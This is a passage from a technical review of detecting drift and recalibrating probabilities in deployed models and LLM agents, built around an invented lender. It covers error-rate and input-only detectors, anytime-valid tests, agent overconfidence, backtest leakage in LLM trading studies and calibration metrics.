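GLOVE would be a poor fit for loan outcomes, though. It works best when an action nearly always has the same result, so that one unexpected result suggests a change. Whether a borrower will default is uncertain even when nothing has changed. In the invented lender's group A, 2% of past records are defaults. If the surprise threshold is 1%, a default never counts as a surprise, and the default rate can rise to 3% without triggering a check. If the threshold is above 2%, ordinary defaults count as surprises.

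The number of repetitions is a further obstacle. Yin and Du show that GLOVE's new estimate is close enough to the truth if the number of repetitions is at least

2 × (K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ d²

K is the number of possible outcomes, d is the total error allowed across all outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. A loan has two outcomes, default and repayment, so K is 2. An error of one percentage point in the default rate is also an error of one point in the repayment rate, so d is 0.02. With δ at 5%, the formula gives about 21,900 loans, nearly two years of the lender's business. That number is a worst-case guarantee. For a default rate near 3%, the usual sampling formula gives about 1,100 loans. Even 1,100 loans is more than a month of lending to group A, and the lender would then have to wait for the outcomes.

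### Changed tools and replaced models

An agent can also change while its operator's own code stays the same. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists causes such as new model versions from the vendor, edits to prompts, and changes to the documents or methods used for retrieval. Zhou draws on earlier literature and experience with one clinical research product rather than measured cases.

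In the single-author preprint *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) added one rule to an agent's prompt, telling it to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets. The agent's share of money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) likewise concludes that prompts, user settings and the way market data is presented determine behaviour. Its data include 3,505 agents that traded users' real money for 21 days.

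Replacing an agent's language model can matter as much. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the trading agent FinMem with two OpenAI models over the same six months. On Microsoft shares, it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o. On Amazon shares, it gained 2.8% with GPT-4o-mini and lost 20.1% with GPT-4o.

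Some of that difference may be chance, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Wang found that two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A lender testing whether a new version behaves differently therefore has to run its test applications several times on both versions and check whether the versions differ by more than repeated runs of one version do.

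Replacing a model can also cause drift in the rest of the system. Suppose the invented lender's language model labels each borrower "low risk" or "high risk", and the lender has learned from past outcomes that borrowers with these labels default at rates of 2% and 8%. At first the labels match groups A and B. Then the vendor releases a new version that also labels 100 of the 700 borrowers in group A high risk, although they are no riskier than the rest of the group. The high-risk label now covers 400 borrowers, of whom 26 default, or 6.5%. The borrowers have not changed, but this is real drift for the lender's table of default rates because the table takes the label as its input.

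### Agents in rising and falling markets

Stock markets are a demanding test of how language-model agents cope with new regimes, because prices provide daily feedback and both booms and crashes are on record.

Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a test system that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. They scored agents by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Buying and holding shares scored 0.61 in years when the S&P 500 index rose by at least 20%, and −0.28 in years when it fell by at least 20%. Two agents, FinAgent and FinMem, scored 0.12 and −0.19 in the rising years, and −0.38 and −0.97 in the falling years. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. However, the evidence for falling markets is thin because it probably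 comes from 2008 alone, as the index fell by less than 20% even in 2022.

Wang tested six newer models in the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. On average, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February 2020, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They received up-to-date prices and news throughout, so outdated information does not explain why they sold near the bottom and bought back late.

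In 2022, all six models lost less on average than the 18.6% lost by a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The two studies measure different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that agents are too aggressive in falling markets. Wang's agents lost less mainly because they held a lot of cash. Moving half of a portfolio into cash roughly halves both its losses and its volatility, which leaves the Sharpe ratio about the same. Both studies measured skill by alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, and neither found an agent whose alpha was statistically significant. Wang's estimates also allow for investment styles such as favouring growth stocks.

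### Why old dates leak the answers

A backtest replays past data to estimate what an agent would have done. For dates before its training cutoff, a language model has a more direct form of the leakage problem that affects pretrained forecasters, because its training text probably includes reports of what happened next. Telling the model to ignore those reports does not remove the information from its parameters.

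Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

News can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to share prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. closing price also receives headlines from that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when each headline was released at its real publication time and trades were made at the next opening price.

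Hiding company names and dates makes it harder for a model to recognise the period. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) uses this method because only one of its ten short test periods falls after its main model's cutoff. Li and colleagues did not correct for leakage, but they point out that it would favour the language models, which still did badly. Leakage is a much more serious objection when an agent does well in a backtest.

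The cleanest option is to test agents only on data from after their training cutoff, as *StockBench* (2025) does, or in live markets. In a live test of US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, *AI-Trader* (2025) found that most agents had poor returns and weak risk management, and that their results depended heavily on market conditions. But such tests cover short periods. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* describes a live competition of less than two months in which the rankings reversed between the interim and final results, and concludes that this was too short to separate skill from luck with market conditions.

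An operator must therefore choose between long tests that may leak and clean tests that may cover only one regime. Each new model version makes this harder. Suppose the invented lender's model has a cutoff at the end of December. With a label delay of four months, by the end of August the lender has outcomes for loans made from January to April. If the vendor then switches to a model with a cutoff at the end of June, that model may have learned how the economy developed in those months, and the lender has no clean test data left. The first outcomes for loans made after the new cutoff will arrive in November.

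### Confidence over a whole task

Operators often let an agent act alone only when its confidence is high enough. For a task with many steps, that confidence should refer to the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it as the probability that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. That probability can be far lower than the confidence in any one step. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is about 36%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues for this reason that standard calibration measures are poorly suited to long tasks.

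Agents tend to greatly overestimate their chance of succeeding at a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for this estimate before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the work. Reviewing the finished work did not help them tell successes from failures. Estimates made before the work began tended to distinguish the two better, though the difference was not always significant.

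An operator can instead train a separate model to predict whether a run will succeed. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026), a preprint, examines whether such a predictor stays calibrated on an agent it has never seen. The predictor follows a coding agent's run and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of either success or failure. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 programming tasks, training the predictor on nine agents and testing it on the tenth.

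Across all ten agents, the predictor's average confidence was 1.9 percentage points too high when it predicted success and 10.6 points too high when it predicted failure. Part of the error came from label shift, because some agents succeed more often than others. Correcting for each agent's true success rate reduced the errors to 1.7 and 4.2 points, but an operator wouldn't know a new agent's rate in advance.

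Cao then tested whether the remaining error varied widely between agents. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, one predictor trained on the other eight judged both. The median difference in error within a pair was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions, both below Cao's preset threshold of 5 points for a broad problem. The interval for failure predictions runs from 3.2 to 6.4 points, so a broad problem remains possible.

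Two large errors remained in every check on these tasks. After the correction, success predictions for gpt-5-mini were typically 13.8 points too confident, and failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6 were 11.1 points too confident. Cao could not confirm either error on a second set of tasks. The gpt-5-mini error could not be tested there because the predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success.

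Cao also left the worst failure out of the main comparisons, because the correction doesn't work when every run succeeds. All of gemini-3-pro's test runs succeeded, but the predictor classified 25 of them as failures, with an average confidence of 96%. An operator who relied on the predictor would have stopped those 25 good runs.

A confidence threshold that was safe for one agent may therefore be unsafe for its replacement, so the operator has to compare stated confidence with actual results on the new system. A large error shows up quickly. Before the correction, the predictor was about 97% confident on average when it predicted success for gpt-5-mini, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. In 50 such predictions, an operator would expect one or two failures but see about 11.

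## Detecting drift before and after outcomes arrive

Comparing an agent's predictions with what later happened is the surest way to find drift, but a lender, for example, waits months for the outcomes. Meanwhile, the agent's operators can look for signs of drift in the data they already have. A drift detector is a rule that raises an alarm when incoming data differ too much from earlier data. It can raise a false alarm, miss a change, or catch one too late to prevent much damage.

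The detectors an operator can use depend on how many outcomes arrive and how soon. *STUDD* (2021) separates systems that receive all outcomes from those that receive some or none, and systems that receive outcomes immediately from those that receive them late. The invented lender receives every outcome, but four months late.

### Detectors that follow the error rate

Once the lender knows the outcomes of 1,000 loans, it can compare their default rate with the 3.8% it expects. The standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a rate. For a rate p over n loans, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), or 0.6 percentage points here. After the real drift, the default rate of 5.7% is about 3.1 standard errors too high, which chance would rarely produce. With only 200 outcomes, the same rise is about 1.4 standard errors, so a lender that raises the alarm at two standard errors would miss the drift about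 three times in four.

Many detectors repeat this comparison as each outcome arrives. One of the most cited is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Lu and colleagues credit with introducing separate levels for a warning and for drift. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Mark each prediction as right or wrong. The lender's agent expects every approved borrower to repay, so each default counts as an error.
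2. After each outcome, calculate the error rate p since the start and its standard error s.
3. Keep the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
4. If p + s rises above p_min + 2 × s_min, give a warning and start training a new model alongside the old one.
5. If p + s rises above p_min + 3 × s_min, declare drift and switch to the new model.

DDM assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate stays level or falls while nothing changes. It also averages over the whole record, so it detects drift more slowly after a long good record. Ignoring chance variation, if the invented lender's real drift began after 10,000 normal loans, DDM would need the outcomes of about 2,600 more loans to declare drift, and about 5,000 more if it began after 50,000.

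ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this problem. It keeps a window of recent results, tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the average error in the two parts. If the difference is too large for any cut, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In the version that common software uses, "too large" means more than

√(2 × v × L × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)) + ⅔ × L × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

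Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, and v is the variance of all the results. L is ln(2 × ln(n) ÷ δ), where n is n₀ + n₁ and δ sets how readily the detector raises an alarm. With δ at 5%, ADWIN would need just over 2,000 outcomes after 10,000 normal loans, and about 1,700 after 50,000. A longer record helps because it gives a more precise estimate of the old default rate.

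Both detectors track the error rate, which also rises to 5.0% under the lender's harmless covariate shift. With enough data, both would flag a model that is still correct. The lender can avoid this by monitoring calibration-in-the-large, the gap between actual and predicted default rates, which widens only under the real drift.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

The more often an operator checks for drift, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a monthly test has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm each time it runs, the chance of at least one in a year is about 24%.

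*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated yes-or-no data in which the true rate never changed. An ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when run once, but soon exceeded it when rerun after every new result. Dividing the 10% among all the checks brought the false-alarm rate back within 10% but made the test much less sensitive.

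They propose a test that an operator can check at any time:

1. Choose a loss, a score between 0 and 1 for how bad each prediction was, and a tolerance for how much the average loss may rise.
2. On cases held back before deployment, estimate the average loss and add a margin for chance. This gives an upper bound on the old loss.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound must hold at all times at once, not just at one chosen time.
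4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the true average loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the operator chose in advance. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the distribution can keep changing in any way. The guarantee also holds when outcomes arrive late, but they delay the alarm.

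The test can fail if its bound is too loose. The classic bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) to the estimate from n held-back cases. With 1,000 of the invented lender's loans and δ at 2.5%, it adds 4.3 percentage points to the 3.8% default rate, giving an upper bound of 8.1%. A rise to 5.7% would therefore never trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when the loss varies little, as it does for a rare event like default.

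They tried the test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using images distorted in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance of 10%, even though this change looks almost harmless to a person and some of the other distortions, such as blur, were much more visible.

"Harmful" here means that the average loss has risen, which can happen even when the model's probabilities are right. A common loss for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The lender's average Brier score is 0.036 before the rate rise, 0.047 after the covariate shift and 0.053 after the real drift. The covariate shift raises the score because defaults in group B are harder to predict, even with the right probability. With a tolerance of 0.005 and enough data, the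 test would raise an alarm after either change.

The test also averages over all the time since deployment, so late drift takes longer to show, as with DDM. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, though on average not before 1/δ tests have started. If the lender started one test a month with δ at 5%, it could expect at least 20 months before a false alarm. If it started a test with every loan at the same δ, the guaranteed average wait would be only 20 loans.

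For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss has risen more, so the changes that take longest to detect also cost the least per loan.

### Detectors that use only inputs

While they wait for outcomes, credit companies often monitor applicants with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides people into groups and compares each group's old share p with its new share q:

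PSI = sum over groups of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

When the invented lender's borrower mix shifts from 70/30 to an even split, the two terms of the population stability index are 0.067 and 0.102, for a total of about 0.17. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary reading, in which an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. This harmless covariate shift is therefore above the first warning threshold of 0.1. Under the harmful real drift, the index is 0 because the mix of borrowers stays the same.

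These fixed lines don't adjust for the amount of data or the number of groups, a weakness the same review discusses. If an analyst draws two samples of 100 people from an unchanged population and divides them into ten equal groups, the index will average about 0.18 by chance. In large samples, the lines can be too lax. If group A's share fell from 70% to 65% between two months of 1,000 loans each, the index would be only 0.01, although chance would rarely cause such a fall.

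Two-sample tests take the amount of data into account. They estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe two that are common in drift detection:

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one numerical input, such as income. For every income level, it finds the share of old borrowers and the share of new borrowers who earn less. Its result is the largest gap between these two shares.
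- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes all the inputs together and scores how similar any two borrowers are. It adds the average similarity among old borrowers to the average among new ones, then subtracts twice the average between old and new. To learn how large a result chance can produce, the analyst shuffles the borrowers between the two samples many times and recalculates it.

Testing each input separately can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. Suppose high earners used to ask for large loans and now ask for small ones, while low earners do the reverse. The distributions of incomes and loan sizes may each look the same as before. When Hinder and colleagues created artificial drift of this kind, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did little better than guessing.

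Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst labels old cases 0 and recent cases 1, trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. If it does clearly better than guessing, the inputs have changed. This method can only detect changes that the classifier is able to learn. D3, one such detector, normally uses logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. In tests by Hinder and colleagues, this version worked when all the data moved in one direction but was no better than chance on the two datasets where only the correlation changed. A random forest did better on one of them.

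An operator can also estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If the model's probabilities are still calibrated, the average predicted risk equals the expected default rate. For the lender, this works perfectly under the covariate shift but fails completely under the real drift, because the method assumes calibration and the real drift breaks it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that such assumptions are difficult to check without outcomes.

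| Figure the invented lender calculates from inputs | No change | Harmless covariate shift | Harmful real drift | Assumption needed to treat it as a measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | A larger change in the mix does more harm |
| AUC of a classifier that separates old from new borrowers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Easily separated data are harmful data |
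| Average predicted default rate | 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% | The model is still calibrated |

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal real drift

Hinder and colleagues define drift as a dependence between data and time. A detector that receives only inputs can test whether the inputs, X, depend on time. Real drift means that the outcome, Y, depends on time among cases with the same X, so even a better statistic could not detect it without data on Y. Hinder and colleagues therefore treat detection without outcomes as a search for changes in P(X) only.

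A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect real drift, a change in P(Y|X), if P(X) stays the same. The inputs have the same distribution whether or not the drift has occurred, so the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it also has only a 5% chance of catching the drift.

Input monitoring can still help if real drift usually comes with a change in inputs. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Time to Retrain?* that many detectors presented as finding concept drift implicitly rely on this assumption. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which detectors without labels found changes in P(Y given X) only when the inputs changed too.

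*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that neither the presence nor the severity of input drift reliably indicates real drift. In the traffic forecasts discussed earlier, the measured size of a shift also did not predict the error. Even when the two kinds of drift are connected, the connection can be too weak to use. Under the lender's pure label shift, group A's share falls from 70% to 69.3%. The lender would need about 39,000 loans, more than three years of business, before that fall reached three standard errors.

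*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025), adapts the control charts that factories use to spot faulty production. They report that their method detects more drift than earlier ones with the same amount of computation. This is useful for a company that scores a huge number of accounts at regular intervals, but like other detectors that work without labels, the method can't detect drift that leaves the inputs, and therefore the model's scores, unchanged.

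### Early signs of late outcomes

Between the application and the final outcome, a lender receives partial information about how each loan is performing, often starting with whether the borrower makes the first payment.

In normal months, 50 of the invented lender's 1,000 borrowers miss their first payment, and 30 of those 50 (60%) later default. Of the other 950, only 8 default. After the real drift, 82 borrowers miss their first payment. If both groups still default at their old rates, the lender can expect about 49 defaults among those 82 and about 8 among the other 918, for a total of about 57.

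Missed payments are an earlier and clearer sign of drift than defaults. Their number is 4.6 standard errors above normal, compared with 3.1 for defaults, because missed payments are more common. If the lender notices the drift after one month rather than four and stops the losses at once, it has 19 unexpected defaults instead of 76.

The relation between the early sign and the outcome can also drift. A failure in the payment system could cause 82 borrowers to miss a payment without making any of them less able to repay, so the lender would turn away good customers. Missing a real rise in defaults is more dangerous. If borrowers make the first payment from savings and run into trouble in the third month, missed first payments stay at 50 and the forecast stays at 38 defaults, even though 57 borrowers will default. A payment holiday removes the sign altogether. The lender therefore has to check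 each early sign against final outcomes as they arrive.

The lender also has to compare loans of the same age, because new loans have had less time to default. A group with many new loans will look safer than it is. The lender should compare defaults in the first three months of this spring's loans with defaults in the first three months of last spring's.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more formal way to combine a few true outcomes with many guesses. A second model guesses the missing outcomes, and a small set of known outcomes corrects the guesses:

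estimated loss = average loss using guesses, on cases without outcomes + (average true loss − average loss using guesses), on cases with outcomes

The term in brackets measures the average error of the guesses, and including it keeps the estimate right on average even when the guesses are poor. Good guesses make the estimate less noisy, so the test can raise an alarm earlier. Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's and compared the two tests, with one known outcome for every 15 unknown.

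On images that gradually became noisier, the model's true loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only known outcomes did so at about step 800. A method that used no outcomes raised no alarm during the experiment. On a language model that received increasingly hard questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only known outcomes at about step 530. An adaptive version raised the alarm sooner when its guesses were better, needing 509 steps on average with the weakest guessing model and 450 with the strongest. The gain over using known outcomes alone is modest, and the experiments allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

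The method needs a random sample of current cases with known outcomes. A lender doesn't have one, because the only current loans with final outcomes are those that failed very early. If the lender corrected the guesses with loans from four months ago, it would be assuming that the guesses are still wrong in the same way, and drift may have changed that. The method suits an operator who can pay someone to check a random sample, such as a company that monitors a chatbot's answers.

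### Thresholds, many inputs and seasons

Every detector needs a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower threshold finds changes sooner but causes more false alarms. If the invented lender raises an alarm whenever 1,000 loans produce 51 or more defaults, about two standard errors above normal, it will have a false alarm in 2.3% of normal months, or about one every three and a half years. It will catch the real drift in the first month's outcomes 81% of the time. If it waits for 57 defaults, about three standard errors above normal, false alarms fall to about one in 500 months, but the first month's outcomes reveal the drift only 52% of the time. On average, the higher threshold needs 0.7 more months of outcomes to detect the drift, which leads to about 13 more unexpected defaults. For this lender, avoiding a false alarm every few years doesn't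 seem worth those extra defaults, unless each alarm stops all lending.

Monitoring many inputs produces more false alarms. If a lender tests 50 unrelated inputs each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 92% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 50 and tests each input at 0.1%. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. The uncorrected test catches a change of three standard errors in a single input 85% of the time, while the corrected test misses it more than half the time. As Hinder and colleagues added inputs that never changed, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test more often reported drift in data that had none. They advise against testing inputs one at a time when there are many of them and false alarms have serious consequences.

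A detector also needs a suitable period to compare with. Suppose default rates climb by 0.19 percentage points a month for ten months. A lender that compares each month with the one before will see a rise of about a fifth of a standard error and will almost certainly ignore it every time. A fixed reference period would reveal the climb, but it causes false alarms when the data have a yearly cycle. If defaults always peak after Christmas, a lender that compares January with October will report drift every winter. Comparing each January with the previous one removes the cycle, but both figures contain chance variation, so the difference between them is about 1.4 times as noisy as either figure alone.

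A detector that compares the older and newer halves of a window can also miss a temporary change. Hinder and colleagues describe a stream that moves from one state to another and back. If the split falls in the middle of the second state, both halves contain the same mixture and the comparison shows no difference. A detector could miss a three-month payment holiday in this way.

Ordinary changes in real data can trigger frequent alarms in a detector designed for stable conditions. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* set thresholds on shuffled data, where no time pattern remained, and then applied them to two real streams in their natural order. The detectors raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of runs with no planted change. Many of these alarms were triggered by other real changes in the data, and some of the excess arose because neighbouring cases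 resembled one another. Setting the thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the planted changes. A lender should therefore test any detector on several years of its own data, in their original order, before relying on the detector's stated false-alarm rate.

### Drift hidden by averages

Drift can also be severe in one part of the data but go undetected in the total. Suppose 50 of the invented lender's group A borrowers live in a town whose main employer closes, and their default rate rises from 2% to 20%. The town now has 10 defaults instead of 1, a jump that chance would almost never produce. But the total rises only from 38 to 47, or 1.5 standard errors, which is below both thresholds above.

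Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, monitor such parts separately. They use a standard algorithm to cluster cases with similar inputs, then run a separate ADWIN detector on the errors in each cluster. When a detector raises an alarm, they update the model for that cluster only. On five datasets, this reduced retraining effort by up to 75% and kept accuracy competitive with methods that update the whole model. However, constant retraining on recent data was often the most accurate.

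The comparison somewhat favours local detection. The datasets had no dates, so Cabrera Martin and colleagues created the drift themselves by changing the data cluster by cluster. Real changes may cut across clusters. If a lender grouped its borrowers by age and income, for example, a rate rise would hurt everyone with a variable-rate mortgage, whatever their cluster.

Smaller groups also provide fewer outcomes. If the town's default rate rose only from 2% to 3%, the lender would need about 1,800 loans there, or three years of lending, to see a rise of three standard errors. And a lender that monitors 20 towns has 20 chances of a false alarm. Local monitoring is therefore best at finding large changes in groups the operator has a reason to watch.

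### Comparing detectors

A drift detector's published score depends on how researchers count its alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a maximum delay after each known change as a true detection, later alarms within that delay as repeats, and all others as false. If repeats counted as false alarms, a detector that raised three alarms within the allowed time after one change would appear to have made two mistakes.

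Average delay can also mislead because Cerqueira and colleagues calculate it only over the changes that a detector finds. A detector that catches one change in ten immediately and misses the rest therefore scores better on average delay than one that catches all ten after a short wait. Readers need the share of missed changes alongside the delay.

Oda compared detectors on artificial streams with a change of rule, only a covariate shift, or no change. With the default settings of common software, EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors, raised a false alarm on every unchanged stream. D3 raised none on those streams but missed every change of rule, as expected of a detector that uses only inputs.

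Oda then adjusted each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanged streams, which makes the comparison fairer:

| Detector | Result after adjustment |
|---|---|
| DDM and EDDM | No setting tried was free of false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley, which adds up deviations from the average error | Missed all rule changes in a standard test stream called SEA |
| ADWIN | Missed 60% of the rule changes in SEA |

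The adjusted error-tracking detectors still raised an alarm on the pure covariate shift, where retraining gains little. Oda's detector raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified every type of change correctly. But Oda designed both the detector and the comparison, and ran each stream only ten times. Ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

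Requiring zero false alarms is also stricter than most operators would choose. ADWIN's 60% therefore shows that a well-regarded detector can miss clear changes at a strict setting, but it isn't an estimate of how often the detector would fail a lender.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer, a detector that uses some outcomes rather than all or none. It groups recent cases into clusters and has experts label a small sample from them, at most about 1% of the cases. It then trains a second model on these labels and raises an alarm when that model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before. On private data at the telecoms company Ericsson, where some of the team work, they report 57.1% better precision (the share of alarms that correspond to real changes) than the leading earlier method of this kind, with 99% fewer labels.

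CDSeer can detect real drift even when the inputs haven't changed, because it receives some current outcomes. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) uses labels even more sparingly. It monitors without them and requests some only to confirm a suspected change, because alarms based on the model's outputs alone are often false. Both methods work when an expert can supply the right answer on request, for example by deciding whether a router has failed. No expert can say today whether a new borrower will default next year, so a lender can buy early labels only for loans it has already made.

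## Recalibrating an agent's probabilities

When more borrowers default than the model predicted, the easiest fix is usually to recalibrate it. The operator first has to measure how far off the model's probabilities are and for which borrowers.

### Measuring calibration

The basic check sorts past cases into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases in which the event happened. A reliability diagram plots the predictions on the horizontal axis and the observed rates on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. After real drift at the invented lender, the points lie above the diagonal, with 2% predicted and 3% observed for group A, and 8% predicted and 12% observed for group B. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the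 bin's average prediction instead of the bin's midpoint, and adds error bars. With one month of loans, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for group A and 1.9 for group B.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed rate|

For the real drift, with one bin per group, that is 70% × 1 + 30% × 4, or 1.9 percentage points.

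The measured ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binned ECE can be lower than the true ECE but never higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. With ten bins of equal width, the lender's 2% and 8% predictions both fall in the lowest bin. If group A's defaults rose from 14 to 21 while group B's fell from 24 to 17, the ECE would be zero with these bins and 1.4 points with a separate bin for each group.

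Narrow bins can instead inflate the ECE, because each contains few cases. Even if the lender's model were perfectly calibrated, chance would produce an average monthly ECE of about 0.7 points with two bins. If the model gave every borrower a slightly different probability and the analyst used ten bins for each group, chance alone would produce about 2.2 points, more than the real drift does with two bins. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on a test of general knowledge differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Giving each bin the same number of cases avoids nearly empty bins, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that it also reduces bias.

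The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with how predictable the outcomes are. For borrowers with predicted risk f and true risk p, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (p − f)²

Only the second term measures miscalibration, and the first remains even when the prediction is right. After the real drift, the second term makes up about 1% of the lender's average score, although both predictions are a third too low. The score is therefore most useful for comparing two sets of predictions on the same loans.

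### Checking by group and by period

Errors can also cancel between groups of people, so *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates the ECE within each group and reports the worst. Calibration within many overlapping groups is called multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a multicalibration algorithm that doesn't require anyone to list protected groups in advance. They report that it is part of hundreds of production models at Meta, where most of the team works.

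Calibration also needs to be checked separately for each period. The model trained on the half-and-half pool of calm and strained loans would predict the right total over a year with six months of each, but it would be wrong every month. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) found that three models that predicted clicks on advertisements gave probabilities that were too low on a Sunday and Monday and too high by Wednesday. An average over the four days tested would have hidden much of this error.

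### Correcting with known outcomes

The correction that needs the least data multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Multiplying them adds a constant to their logarithm, so statisticians call this shifting the intercept. Saerens and colleagues gave a formula for the multiplier in 2002:

new odds = old odds × [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

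Here p is the old overall rate of the event and q is the new one. For the lender, with p at 3.8% and q at 5.7%, the odds multiplier is 1.53. It turns 2% into 3.0% and 8% into 11.7%, close to the true 3% and 12%. Multiplying the probabilities directly by 1.5 would be exact here, but it can produce impossible values, such as 105% for a 70% risk. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, says the odds formula is popular in credit risk because it avoids this.

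The overall default rate can't show which group became riskier. Suppose that only group B changed, and its default rate rose to 14.3%. The lender would again have 57 defaults, 14 in group A and 43 in group B, so it would apply the same multiplier. That would overstate group A's risk (3.0% instead of 2%) and understate group B's (11.7% instead of 14.3%). A lender that set interest rates from these estimates would overcharge group A and lose money on group B.

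Platt scaling can fix this because it has a second number to adjust:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The analyst chooses a and b to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. A value of a above 1 spreads predictions apart, and a value between 0 and 1 pulls them towards 50%. If only group B changed, a = 1.45 and b = 1.76 give exactly 2% and 14.3%. Two numbers can always fit two groups, but with more groups the fit is usually approximate.

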